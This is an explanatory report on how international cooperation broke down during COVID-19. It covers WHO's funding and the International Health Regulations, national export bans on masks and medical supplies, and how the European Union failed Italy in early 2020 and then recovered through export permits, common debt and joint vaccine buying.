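# The breakdown of international cooperation and great-power blame during COVID-19

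## What were governments supposed to do for one another when a new disease appeared?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. Doctors in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China, noticed the first cases in December 2019, and by March 2020 the virus was spreading on every inhabited continent. Governments mostly responded alone. Many banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, many closed their borders without consulting their neighbours, and the United States and China spent much of the year blaming each other. Yet nearly every state had accepted a common set of rules for outbreaks and belonged to an agency whose job was to coordinate the response. How badly cooperation failed depends partly on what governments had promised each other under those rules, which was to share a good deal of information and do very little else.

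### What WHO is and who pays for it

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency, based in Geneva. States founded it in 1948, and their delegates make its main decisions at a yearly meeting, the World Health Assembly. A director-general runs it between meetings. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health minister of Ethiopia, has held that post since 2017.

*International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by the political scientist Jennifer Welsh (2022), describes the three kinds of instrument that WHO's constitution provides. Member states can conclude treaties on health, they can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out, and WHO can issue non-binding recommendations. According to Welsh, the founders assumed that all states wanted less disease and mainly needed common standards, so they built an agency for experts.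 This approach worked against smallpox in the 1970s and SARS in 2003, but much less well against HIV/AIDS and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. After Ebola, WHO set up an emergencies programme and a contingency fund, but just before COVID-19 the fund had collected only about a third of the money it needed.

Members also control the budget. Each pays dues that depend on its wealth and population, but WHO (2025) put these at only 16 per cent of the approved budget for 2020–21. Most of the rest is voluntary, and donors usually decide what it is for, so WHO cannot move money tied to one programme to a new outbreak. The Jamaica Observer (2020) reported that $4.3 billion of a $5.62 billion budget for 2018–19 came with a specified purpose.

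The United States was by far the largest state donor to the WHO. Devex, a news site on development aid, put its payments for 2018–19 at $893 million, which it called 20 per cent of the budget. That is about 16 per cent of the $5.62 billion, close to the "roughly 15%" for 2019 in the World Economic Forum's *How is the World Health Organization funded?* (2020). China gave little beyond its dues. The Straits Times' *Financial contributors to the World Health Organisation (WHO)* (2020) ranks donors by earmarked voluntary contributions, with the United States first at $656 million and China 44th at $10 million. The ranking leaves out dues, so it understates what China paid in total. The positions have since changed. Caixin's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025) reports that China promised $500 million over five years.

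### The duties, in order

The International Health Regulations (IHR) set the rules for outbreaks. The World Health Assembly adopted the current version in 2005, and it came into force in 2007. According to *COVID-19 and China* (Lawrence, 2020), a chronology for the US Congress, the parties are China, the United States and 194 other countries. Under Article 2 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), the rules aim to control the international spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". These aims amount to a bargain in which a state that finds a dangerous disease tells the others early, and they refrain from punishing it with needless restrictions.

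Each state's first duty is to detect unusual outbreaks. It had five years from the date the IHR took effect for it, with possible extensions, to build the capacity to find, assess and report them.

A state must next use a decision chart in an annex to judge whether each event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Because the clock starts at the assessment and not with the first patient, a government whose local officials are slow to report upward can lose a lot of time without plainly missing the deadline. But the threshold for notification is low, since the duty covers every event that *may* amount to an international emergency. A state that is unsure can consult WHO in confidence.

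After notifying, a state must keep sharing "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. The list in Article 6 includes case definitions, laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and whatever affects the spread of the disease, but it does not mention samples of the pathogen.

The regulations also cover states that don't report an outbreak. WHO may pick up reports from other sources, such as the press or doctors' networks, and ask the government to verify them. The government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. WHO first heard of the Wuhan outbreak through public reports of this kind, then asked China for information. If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO may share its information with other states if the danger is grave enough. But it has no right to send in investigators without the government's consent. It must also normally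 reveal the source of an outside report, and Welsh cites the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti's objection that this discourages whistleblowers.

WHO's strongest formal power is to declare a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alarm under the IHR. The director-general must consult the affected state and a committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision and can overrule the state. There is no lower level of alarm. WHO (2020), in its own timeline of the pandemic, gives this as one reason the committee split evenly on 23 January 2020 and the declaration did not come until a week later. A declaration has modest effects. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which Article 1 defines as "non-binding advice".

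Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, states may go further than WHO advises if their measures rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and restrict travel and trade no more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health adequately. If a measure keeps travellers or goods out, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its health reasons. The state must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and a country affected by the measure can ask for talks.

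Article 43 applies much more clearly to border closures than to bans on exporting masks. The IHR define a health measure as a procedure to prevent the spread of disease, and a government that hoards equipment for its own hospitals is hardly stopping disease at the border. No other article obliges a state to supply its neighbours either. The nearest is Article 44, under which states "undertake to collaborate with each other, to the extent possible", on detection, logistics and funding. Because of the qualifier "to the extent possible", a government that decides it can do nothing has not clearly broken the article.

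### No penalty for a breach

The International Health Regulations (IHR) set no penalties, such as fines or trade sanctions, for states that break them. Under Article 56, states that disagree about the IHR should negotiate. They can refer the dispute to the WHO director-general if both agree, and arbitration binds only states that have accepted it.

An official review of the IHR in 2011 called the lack of enforceable sanctions their most important structural shortcoming, and a panel on the Ebola response returned to the idea of sanctions in 2015. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) criticized the panel's treatment of the idea, pointing out that most international agreements have no sanctions either and that the panel had not asked why earlier calls for them led nowhere. Part of the answer, according to Welsh, is that governments rarely seek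 compensation for each other's travel and trade restrictions because each wants to stay free to impose its own.

WHO can embarrass a government. During SARS, it acted on unofficial information and shamed governments that resisted, and critics then accused it of exceeding its powers. Welsh concludes that much depends on how far a particular director-general is willing to go.

Two inquiries into the COVID-19 response disagreed about whether the rules were to blame. The committee that reviewed the IHR found them basically sound. According to the World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the committee concluded that many states had applied the rules only in part and that WHO had not used all its authority. The Independent Panel, which the World Health Assembly had requested, blamed the system itself. It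 called the alert system "too slow—and too meek" and WHO "under-powered", as Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reported. The findings overlap, though, because if many states ignore a rule without consequence, the rule may be weak too. Later amendments have changed parts of the IHR, but the 24-hour duty remains.

### The political bodies

WHO deals with health ministries, while other bodies handle money, trade and security, and three of those matter here. The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of rich democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) in which the European Union also takes part. The Group of Twenty (G20) is a wider forum that includes China, India and Russia, and its members account for about 80 per cent of world output and two thirds of the world's people. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every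 UN member, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them.

### Why states hold back

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does best by holding back, though all would gain if all contributed. Suppose that ten countries can each spend $100 million on laboratories that catch outbreaks early, and that each country's laboratories save each of the ten countries $20 million. If everyone pays, each country spends $100 million and saves $200 million. But a finance minister who considers only their own country's finances sees that it would spend $100 million to save $20 million, and that the other nine countries' laboratories would protect its population either way. If all ten ministers therefore decline to pay, nobody builds a laboratory and every country is worse off than if all had paid.

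Early warning is hard to fund in this way because it is a global public good, which benefits all countries whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually add that one country's use of such a good leaves no less for the others. The standard example is the end of an epidemic. Brown and Susskind (2020) argue in *International cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* that much of the work of controlling COVID-19 is a global public good, and that only international cooperation can deliver it.

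Once a government reports an outbreak, other countries may cancel flights and stop buying its goods. This gives the only state that knows about the outbreak a reason to delay reporting it. After Ebola, the World Bank set up a facility meant partly to compensate countries for the cost of declaring an outbreak.

Welsh doubts that free riding, or benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, was the main difficulty in pandemics. Vaccines and virus samples are not public goods in the economist's sense, since a dose that goes to one patient cannot go to another and an owner can refuse to share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu, arguing that developing countries gave their viruses away and then faced high prices for the vaccines. Stricter enforcement of reporting duties would not have settled this dispute over distribution. Rich countries could also hope to protect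 themselves for a while, whatever happened elsewhere. Her objection is a good one for masks and vaccines, but it is weaker for information about a new virus, because one country's silence puts all the others at risk. The IHR covered information in detail but barely addressed the sharing of scarce supplies.

### The eve of the pandemic, and a timeline

The United States and China, the world's two largest economies, had been fighting a trade war since 2018, with each raising tariffs on the other's goods. On 15 January 2020, eight days before the Wuhan lockdown, they signed a "phase one" deal in which China promised to buy more American products, but most of the tariffs stayed in place.

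Most of the dates below come from Lawrence and from WHO.

- **31 December 2019:** WHO picks up public reports of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan.
- **3 January 2020:** Chinese officials give WHO information on the cluster.
- **11 January:** Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus.
- **13 January:** Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China.
- **15 January:** The United States and China sign the phase-one trade deal.
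- **20 January:** China confirms that the virus passes from person to person.
- **21 January:** The United States announces its first case.
- **23 January:** Wuhan goes into lockdown.
- **30 January:** WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern.
- **31 January:** President Trump bars most foreigners who have recently been in mainland China, from 2 February.
- **16 February:** A joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts begins work in China.
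- **11 March:** WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic.
- **13 March:** WHO calls Europe the epicentre.
- **25 March:** G7 ministers meet and issue no joint statement.
- **26 March:** G20 leaders hold an emergency summit by video.
- **14 April:** Trump announces a halt to US funding of WHO.
- **24 April:** WHO and partners launch the ACT-Accelerator, a scheme for sharing tests, treatments and vaccines.
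- **19 May:** The World Health Assembly calls for an independent evaluation of the response.
- **1 July:** The Security Council adopts its first resolution on COVID-19.
- **6 July:** The United States gives formal notice that it will leave WHO.

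## Why did governments ban exports of masks and medical equipment, and what did the bans do?

The International Health Regulations hardly covered medical supplies, so in early 2020 each government decided for itself whether masks made on its territory could be exported. Dozens imposed export restrictions (bans, quotas or licence requirements) to keep masks in the country.

### The shortage began in China

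China was the largest exporter of protective equipment and the first country to run short of it. According to the trade economist Chad Bown's *COVID-19* (2020), China supplied more than 40 per cent of world imports of five main kinds of protective equipment before the pandemic, including masks, gloves and protective garments. Hubei, the province around Wuhan, accounted for more than a third of China's exports of protective garments.

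As the epidemic grew, China bought more medical supplies abroad and exported fewer. Its exports of masks and respirators (tight-fitting masks, such as the N95, that filter fine particles) were 12.5 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2020 than a year earlier, according to *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2022). Exports of protective garments fell by 22.1 per cent, and Hubei accounted for about three quarters of that drop.

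It is unclear how much of this Beijing ordered. Chinese officials denied press reports of export limits, but *Tackling COVID-19 Together* (Evenett 2020) named China among the governments that had since relaxed such limits. Factory closures under lockdown and a surge in domestic demand would have cut exports even without a ban. By April China was exporting nearly twice as many masks as before the pandemic, some of them as publicised gifts. But demand had grown far more, and the average export price was more than eight times its old level.

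### Counting the restrictions

Evenett runs Global Trade Alert, a group at the University of St. Gallen that tracks trade measures. It counted 46 curbs on exports of medical supplies by 54 governments from 1 January to 21 March, and 33 of the curbs dated from March. Governments outnumber curbs presumably because a single European Union rule bound all the member states. The count includes some less obvious methods, such as threatening a manufacturer's operating licence if it kept exporting, or making it sell everything to a state agency that then refused to export.

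The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules among its more than 160 members, counted a broader range of restrictions. Its report *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) put the total on 23 April at 80 countries and customs territories. That figure counts each EU state separately and covers limits on food and toilet paper. By the end of July the WTO's total was nearly 90, according to Casey and Cimino-Isaacs's *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress. Because the two organisations counted different things, the rise from 54 to 80 overstates how fast the restrictions spread in those weeks.

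*Trade policy responses to the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* (Evenett, Fiorini and colleagues, 2022) counts the restrictions on medical goods in force in the middle of each month. There were 6 in February, 49 in March, 120 in April and a peak of 126 in May. Governments were also cutting tariffs and other barriers to medical imports, and 170 of those measures were in force in mid-May. Many countries did both, trying to attract foreign supplies while keeping their own. Many others took no trade measures at all.

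### The order to 3M, and India's limits on medicines

By early April the US federal stockpile of protective equipment was almost empty. On 2 April President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry, to make the manufacturer 3M fill federal orders for respirators first. Trump tweeted, "We hit 3M hard today" (Brennan 2020, *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports*).

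The administration had also asked 3M to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The company made the request public the next day and objected to it (3M, 2020). It said that health workers there depended on its respirators and that other governments would probably retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators than before. 3M had reason to worry about retaliation because that same week it had obtained China's approval to ship 10 million respirators from its Chinese plants to the United States.

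On 6 April 3M and the Trump administration announced a deal under which 3M would keep exporting respirators and import 166.5 million from China over three months. Yet the next day the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued a rule restricting exports of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. On 17 April it exempted Canada and Mexico, which had taken 64 per cent of American exports of respirators and surgical masks in 2019. The rest of Latin America got no general exemption, so hospitals there still faced the restriction when buying from American manufacturers, although charities could ship masks to give away. The agency later extended the rule to the end of the year.

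The rule did less damage to Canada and Mexico than the quarrel suggested. From April to December 2020 they received 26 per cent more American masks and respirators than in the same months of 2019, although Bown notes that nobody knows how much more they would have received without the rule. Canada did not want to depend on American goodwill again, so in August its federal government and Ontario announced subsidies for a 3M respirator plant in Canada.

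According to *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?* (Pelc, 2020), India restricted exports more than any other country. This mattered because India makes over half of the world's vaccines and most generic medicines. It banned exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying against COVID-19. After talks with the White House, India lifted that ban for the United States but kept other restrictions.

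### Why one ban leads to another

Suppose two countries, A and B, each make supplies the other needs, and each must choose whether to keep exporting or ban exports. The table shows each country's score for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B stays open | B bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A bans exports** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays open, A does better with a ban, because it keeps its own supplies and still receives B's (4 instead of 3). If B bans exports, A still does better with a ban, because it keeps what it makes (2 instead of 1). A ban is therefore A's best choice whatever B does. B reasons likewise, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had stayed open. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem like the one about laboratories but with two players instead of ten.

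Both countries do better with open trade partly because the disease peaks at different times in each, so each can help supply the other during its peak. Manufacturers also need parts and materials from abroad, so an export ban on those can stop production in the other country.

When one country bans exports, the world price rises, which gives other exporting countries a reason to impose bans too. If three countries each export 100 million masks a month at 50 cents and the first bans exports, the world market loses a third of its supply, and desperate buyers might bid the price up to a dollar. Manufacturers in the second country can then earn twice as much abroad, so its hospitals must also pay a dollar or lose the masks. That gives its government a reason to ban exports, even if it had not planned to. If it does, the price rises further and the third government comes under even more pressure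 to follow. The WTO called this a domino effect, and it can happen without any hostility between the countries. Bown saw a precedent in the late 2000s, when limits on food exports pushed up world prices and prompted other governments to impose their own limits.

Bans can also reduce future supply. They keep existing masks in the country, but a manufacturer that cannot sell abroad has less reason to build a new production line.

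### What trade law allowed

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, generally prohibits bans and quotas on exports, though not export taxes. But it exempts restrictions "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products, and masks fitted that description well in the spring of 2020. Article XX adds a separate exception for measures necessary to protect health, but a government that relies on it has to prove that it applies. A ban that meets the shortage test does not violate Article XI, so it does not need the health exception.

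The rules are stricter for food. A government that limits food exports must consider the food security of importing countries and give notice beforehand, although most developing countries are exempt. No equivalent duty covers ventilators. WTO law does require governments to apply permitted restrictions without discriminating between countries, and exemptions for favoured neighbours may conflict with that requirement.

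Pelc argues that trade rules on export restrictions are loose by design. In 1974 the GATT secretariat concluded that governments had conceded so little on export restrictions because they were reluctant to accept firm rules they might need to suspend in an emergency. Governments seem unlikely to have become more willing since.

Governments were also slow to report their restrictions. A WTO member must notify a new restriction "as soon as possible", and within six months, so a government could meet the deadline without reporting anything during the worst of the shortage. By 23 April, 39 of the 72 members that the WTO believed had restrictions had notified them, counting each EU state individually. By 9 October, according to Evenett and colleagues, members had filed only 58 COVID-19 notifications on anything other than product standards, although the researchers had found 645 changes to export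 and import policy on medical goods and food. Hospitals and purchasing agencies therefore often could not tell which suppliers could still sell to them.

### Prices and poor importers

Evenett and colleagues estimated that the bans raised world prices by 17.7 per cent for protective equipment and 22.2 per cent for masks. They divided the share of each product's world exports that came under a ban by a measure of how strongly import demand responds to price. Bans covered 40 per cent of exports of protective equipment.

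If bans raised prices by about a fifth while Chinese mask prices rose more than eightfold, the surge in demand caused most of the increase that buyers faced. The estimate of the bans' effect is rough. It may be too low because it ignores licence requirements and assumes normal responses to price, although hospitals in a panic will pay almost anything. It could also be too high because it treats every ban as if it had lasted, when some ended within weeks.

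The bans' effect on export quantities is even harder to measure, because a government usually imposed a ban just as its own hospitals needed more supplies, which would have cut exports anyway. EU exports of protective equipment did not surge after the EU's controls expired. Bown takes this as a sign that the controls may not have been holding exports down.

Poor countries were most at risk from the bans. In 2016–18 Cape Verde bought 75 to 91 per cent of its imports of each of five kinds of protective equipment from the EU, and the EU's March rule covered all five. Jamaica got more than half of its imported respirators, masks and gloves from the United States. Ventilators were an even greater worry, because only 25 countries exported more than $10 million worth of them in 2018. Evenett found that one of these countries was in Latin America and none were in Africa, the Middle East or South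 Asia. All these figures predate the pandemic, so they show which countries were at risk but not how many masks or ventilators failed to arrive.

### Does the fear of retaliation restrain exporters?

Because the rules were so permissive, many trade experts hoped that the threat of retaliation would deter bans. If A bans exports in the two-country game and B responds with its own ban from the following month, A scores 4, then 2, then 2. Its three-month total is 8, compared with 9 if it had stayed open. A government that looks far enough ahead should therefore keep exports open. The usual precedent is the American tariff of 1930, which led more than 60 countries to retaliate.

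Pelc tested whether governments were retaliating against each other's export restrictions in 2020, using Global Trade Alert data from January to May. The data contained 10,261 restrictions imposed by 75 countries on 157 trading partners, counting each product and each targeted country separately. If governments were retaliating, the heaviest users of restrictions should have faced more of them from the countries they targeted, but the relationship was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The countries that suffered most were those that needed to import the most, and the United States faced more restrictions than any other country.

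Pelc argues that the countries with the most to gain from an export ban are also the hardest to punish. Canada imports much of its medicine from India, so it could not risk a dispute over exports. The threat of retaliation deters importers like Canada, but they have little to withhold.

The sample includes only countries that restricted at least one product, so it misses any government that feared retaliation too much to impose restrictions. Pelc also could not track the order of events. Still, the result is strong enough to reject the idea that large producers held back for fear of retaliation. It does not address the price spiral, in which governments follow each other's bans to protect their own supplies rather than to punish anyone. India's concession on hydroxychloroquine suggests that a powerful buyer can sometimes negotiate an exemption, but a country like Jamaica has little such bargaining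 power.

### The case for looking after one's own population

Governments answer to their own citizens, and a health minister whose nurses have no masks will struggle to explain why a local factory is shipping them abroad. The game partly supports this reasoning, because a country that stays open while others ban exports gets the worst score. Casey and Cimino-Isaacs report that defenders of the American rule also said it stopped hoarders from evading domestic controls by selling abroad at higher prices, and that it gave Americans priority without banning all exports. Controls may also have kept some prices down. American export prices for masks and respirators to Canada and Mexico peaked at 120 per cent above their old level, far below the Chinese increase.

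Critics replied that the United States imported more than five times as much of this equipment as it exported, so it stood to lose more than gain if other countries copied it. Evenett also argued that governments had better ways to meet the same duty, such as promising to buy a set quantity at a guaranteed minimum price, which would give manufacturers a reason to expand without cutting off foreign buyers.

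Some governments may have banned exports because they could not buy supplies quickly. In *COVID-19, Public Procurement Regimes and Trade Policy*, Hoekman, Shingal and colleagues (2020) found that countries with longer, more complicated public purchasing procedures before the pandemic imposed more restrictions on medical exports, even after allowing for country size and the general quality of government. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with governments choosing bans as the one measure that could take effect immediately.

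Governments' duty to their own populations is a convincing argument for giving them priority for a short period during a real shortage at home. The argument is much weaker for a net importer like the United States. It is strongest for large exporters with overwhelmed hospitals, but their bans also do the most harm to other countries. Some of those countries, such as Cape Verde, have governments with the same duty but few factories to requisition.

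### Vaccines, and how long the limits lasted

In August 2020 Casey and Cimino-Isaacs reported that some economists feared governments would restrict vaccine exports as they had restricted mask exports. To some extent they did. From the end of January 2021 the European Union required manufacturers to get permission before exporting COVID-19 vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to stop a shipment of AstraZeneca doses to Australia. India, which was supposed to make much of the vaccine supply for poorer countries, held back most of its exports from spring until autumn as infections surged at home.

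Importers had fewer ways around these limits on vaccine exports than around a mask ban, because an ordinary factory cannot switch to making vaccines as it can to simple protective gear. In 2020, for example, the Canadian hockey-equipment maker Bauer switched to making face shields, at about five times the price of Chinese ones. A later WTO and World Bank study concluded that restrictive trade policies had hindered fair distribution of vaccines in some cases, according to Devex's *Open trade is key to global health security*.

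Many of the 2020 restrictions were brief. Those on medical goods lasted 58 days on average, counting only those with a recorded end date by July, according to Hoekman and colleagues. They ranged from 2 days in Slovenia to 137 in Azerbaijan. In May 2020, 42 WTO members promised to lift their emergency measures as soon as possible, but the United States, the EU and China did not join them. By mid-October 2021, 45 of the 117 export restrictions that the WTO had recorded since the outbreak were still in force, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports*. The WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2024) put the number at 15 in October 2024.

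## How did the European Union fail Italy, and how did it recover?

The treaties of the European Union (EU) leave health mostly to national governments, so the European Commission, the EU's permanent executive, could ask a member state to give masks to a neighbour but could not order it to. The EU should otherwise have been one of the easiest places to share masks, because its 27 member states trade freely in a single market and have a court whose rulings bind them, and 19 of them used the euro in 2020. Italy, the first member with a large outbreak, was also the first to suffer from the Commission's lack of authority.

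### A request without offers

The Commission had been trying to coordinate the member states since January. Only 12 of the 27 joined the first call of its committee of national health officials on 17 January, and Italy's representative had missed the email, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Crisis at the commission* (2020). Ten days later the member states reported that they were well prepared and mentioned no need for more protective equipment, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19* (2021). But some had let their stocks run down. France held 1.7 billion masks in 2011 but only 117 million in early 2020, and Belgium ordered 38 million destroyed in 2017 and did not replace them.

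In February member states also gave China 56 tonnes of supplies, hoping to contain the virus there. Italy itself sent 1.5 tonnes. The last flight left Vienna on 23 February. Three days later, Italy asked the other members for protective equipment through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, under which the Commission passes on requests for emergency help and other governments decide what to offer. No government offered anything. Janez Lenarčič, the commissioner for crisis management, later said the Commission understood how scarce the equipment was only when nobody replied.

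In *The EU Is Abandoning Italy in Its Hour of Need*, Maurizio Massari, Italy's ambassador to the EU, compared the silence to the response to the refugee crisis, when countries not yet affected were also mostly unwilling to help. Depleted stocks explain the lack of help for Italy at least as well as unwillingness does.

The restrictions on medical supplies that followed were harder to excuse. France requisitioned masks on 3 March, and the next day Germany restricted exports of masks, gloves and other equipment, even to other EU countries. Germany's health minister argued that masks were going to the highest bidders instead of the places that needed them most, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amid pandemic, Italy finds that EU stands for 'Europeans Useless'* (2020). Politico's *Health ministers squabble over face masks at coronavirus talks* (2020) reported that Italy also required official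 permission for exports. When EU health ministers met on 6 March, smaller states protested against the German, French and Czech restrictions.

The restrictions stopped goods already on their way to customers. On 5 March France seized about four million masks that the Swedish company Mölnlycke was sending from Lyon to Spain and Italy. After two weeks of pressure from the Swedish government, it released only two million, according to *France forced to return face masks it confiscated from Spain* (The Olive Press, 2020). Another seizure may have been accidental. On 17 March Czech police seized 680,000 masks and respirators in an anti-trafficking raid on a warehouse. About 100,000 of them turned out to be a Chinese gift to Italy, Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

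Governments also brought back checks at their shared borders. Most EU members belong to the Schengen area, where travellers normally cross borders without controls. Fourteen of these members reintroduced controls because of COVID-19, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Lorries queued for hours at some crossings in March.

Italian opinion of the EU fell sharply. In a late-March poll cited by the Centre for European Reform, 72 per cent of Italians said the EU had not contributed "at all" to dealing with the pandemic, and trust in it had dropped from 34 per cent to 25 per cent. Publicised aid from China and Russia made the EU look worse by comparison. In April the pollster Tecnè found that 42 per cent would leave the EU, up from 26 per cent in November 2018, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Some newspapers put the figure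 at 49 per cent, probably by leaving out people with no opinion. But a quarter of the would-be leavers said they would stay if the EU approved concrete help for Italy.

### Moving the barrier to the outer border

On 13 March the European Commission set out its legal case against the national bans in an annex to its *Coordinated economic response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020). EU law is stricter here than the world trade rules, which permit temporary bans during critical shortages. Article 35 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits export restrictions between members. Article 36 allows exceptions to protect health, but only if the measures are proportionate. The Commission argued that a simple ban could never be proportionate, because it keeps masks in the country, where hoarders can still buy them, without getting them to the people who need them.

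The next day the Commission adopted a regulation that made it easier for France and Germany to give way. For six weeks from 15 March, exporters needed a national permit to sell masks, gloves, goggles, face shields or protective garments outside the EU. With every member controlling exports to the rest of the world, Germany could supply Italy with less risk that an Italian wholesaler would resell the masks to a higher bidder overseas.

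Germany agreed to loosen its export ban on 14 March, 17 days after Italy's request, and ended its restrictions on sales within the EU on 19 March (Lester, 2020, *Germany lifts export ban on medical protective equipment*). Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, said that France had also agreed to allow exports to Italy after "intense discussions".

This solution shifted some of the burden to countries outside the EU. Bown estimated that even after the Commission exempted Switzerland, Norway and several other places on 20 March, the permit rule covered products that had earned EU exporters $10.3 billion in the remaining countries in 2019. The Commission extended a revised version for 30 days from 26 April. The authorities approved 95 per cent of more than 1,300 applications in that period, so the rule was fairly mild by then. The approval rate does not cover the first six weeks,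 when shortages were worse, or exporters who never applied.

### Doctors, patients and an apology

Other help came mostly from individual governments. Germany sent Italy equipment on 21 and 22 March, and by 1 April its hospitals had taken in 20 severely ill Italian patients, according to *International and European Emergency Assistance to EU Member States*. French patients went to Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Poland sent 15 doctors and paramedics to Brescia, and Romania and Norway sent medical teams to Bergamo and Milan with some EU funding.

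The EU's own supplies were tiny. On 19 March the Commission created a stockpile of medical equipment under rescEU, its reserve for disasters. The first masks reached Italy on 25 April, according to Agence Europe's *Covid-19, rescEU's medical equipment stockpile, has delivered its first masks to Italy*, two months after the request. By 30 June the stockpile had delivered 370,000 masks to six countries. Some estimates put Europe's needs in April at 10 million masks a day, a rate at which all 370,000 would have lasted less than an hour.

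On 16 April, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament that too many had not been there in time when Italy needed help, and offered Italy "a heartfelt apology". Paolo Gentiloni, the Italian commissioner for the economy, welcomed the apology. He called the refusal to send masks "shameful" but said the humiliation had lasted only a few days, according to Adnkronos' *Europe's denial of protective gear to coronavirus-hit Italy was shameful*.

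### From emergency loans to common debt

Italy had also entered the pandemic deep in debt, and investors were demanding higher interest from its government than from Germany's, a gap known as the spread. On 12 March Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said "we are not here to close spreads". According to *Italian Euroscepticism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Fontana, 2020), many Italians took this as abandonment. Six days later the ECB reversed course and announced it would buy €750 billion of public and private debt. Such purchases lower interest rates by adding a very large buyer to the market.

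Even at lower interest rates, Italy still had to repay what it borrowed. On 25 March Italy and eight other governments asked for "coronabonds", which EU countries would issue together, but Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland refused. In early April finance ministers instead agreed on a €540 billion package of loans and credit, including €240 billion for health costs from the euro area's bailout fund. Italy could have borrowed up to €37 billion from that fund but never did, because many Italian politicians feared that austerity would follow.

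Another €100 billion went to SURE, a scheme to protect jobs. The Commission borrowed money on the markets and lent it to governments that were paying companies to keep idle workers on their payrolls. By the end of 2022 it had lent €98.4 billion to 19 countries, and Italy had borrowed the most.

Germany dropped its opposition to common debt in May. On the 18th Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that the EU borrow €500 billion and give it to the worst-hit regions and industries as grants. On 21 July, after more than four days of talks, all 27 leaders agreed on NextGenerationEU, a recovery fund of €750 billion at 2018 prices, with €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. The Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden, which had resisted grants, accepted them in return for a smaller amount and larger discounts on their payments to the EU budget.

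The dispute over grants was about who would repay the money. Suppose the EU borrows €100 billion and passes €20 billion of it to a country with a tenth of the EU's economy. If the €20 billion is a loan, the country owes all of it. If the EU gives out the full €100 billion as grants, the EU budget repays the debt, and members fund that budget roughly in proportion to their economies. The country then repays about €10 billion after receiving €20 billion, and the other members repay the rest of the debt.

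Italy became the fund's largest beneficiary, but it did not receive its first €24.9 billion until August 2021. Each government had to devote at least 37 per cent of its plan to the climate and 20 per cent to digital projects, and most payments depended on meeting agreed targets.

### Buying vaccines together

In June 2020 governments agreed that the Commission would negotiate vaccine contracts for all 27 members, so that they would not outbid each other as they had for masks. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, so the Commission ordered from several developers. By November 2021 it had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses.

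The EU signed its vaccine contracts later than Britain and the United States, and began vaccinating on 27 December 2020, almost three weeks after Britain. AstraZeneca then delivered only about a quarter of the doses the EU expected in the first three months of 2021. EU auditors later criticised the lack of specific provisions for supply disruptions, according to EUbusiness. By the end of August, however, 70 per cent of adults in the EU had completed their first course of vaccination. The delay left more people unprotected during a deadly winter, but joint buying gave small and poor members access to the same vaccines as Germany.

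### Why was repair possible?

The problem eased partly because Chinese factories were exporting far more masks by April, which gave governments less reason to hoard them. But Germany loosened its export ban in mid-March, when masks were still scarce and its own infections were rising fast, so there must have been other reasons too.

The EU could impose export permits within days because it has a standing executive, the Commission, and treaty power over trade with the rest of the world. But the Commission could do almost nothing for Italy in February, when it had no stock of masks and no power over those held by others. Its joint purchase of protective equipment failed to find a supplier at first, and the first masks did not arrive until 8 June.

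The EU's court never ruled on the mask bans, and a case would have outlasted the shortage. The threat of a case may still have helped, since Germany gave way a day after the Commission published its legal argument. But EU law did little to limit border controls. Governments notified the Commission of controls 150 times by June 2021, and the auditors found that the notices did not show the controls were a last resort. The Commission issued no opinion on any of the pandemic controls. Legal pressure seems to have worked on masks because the Commission also offered governments something in return.

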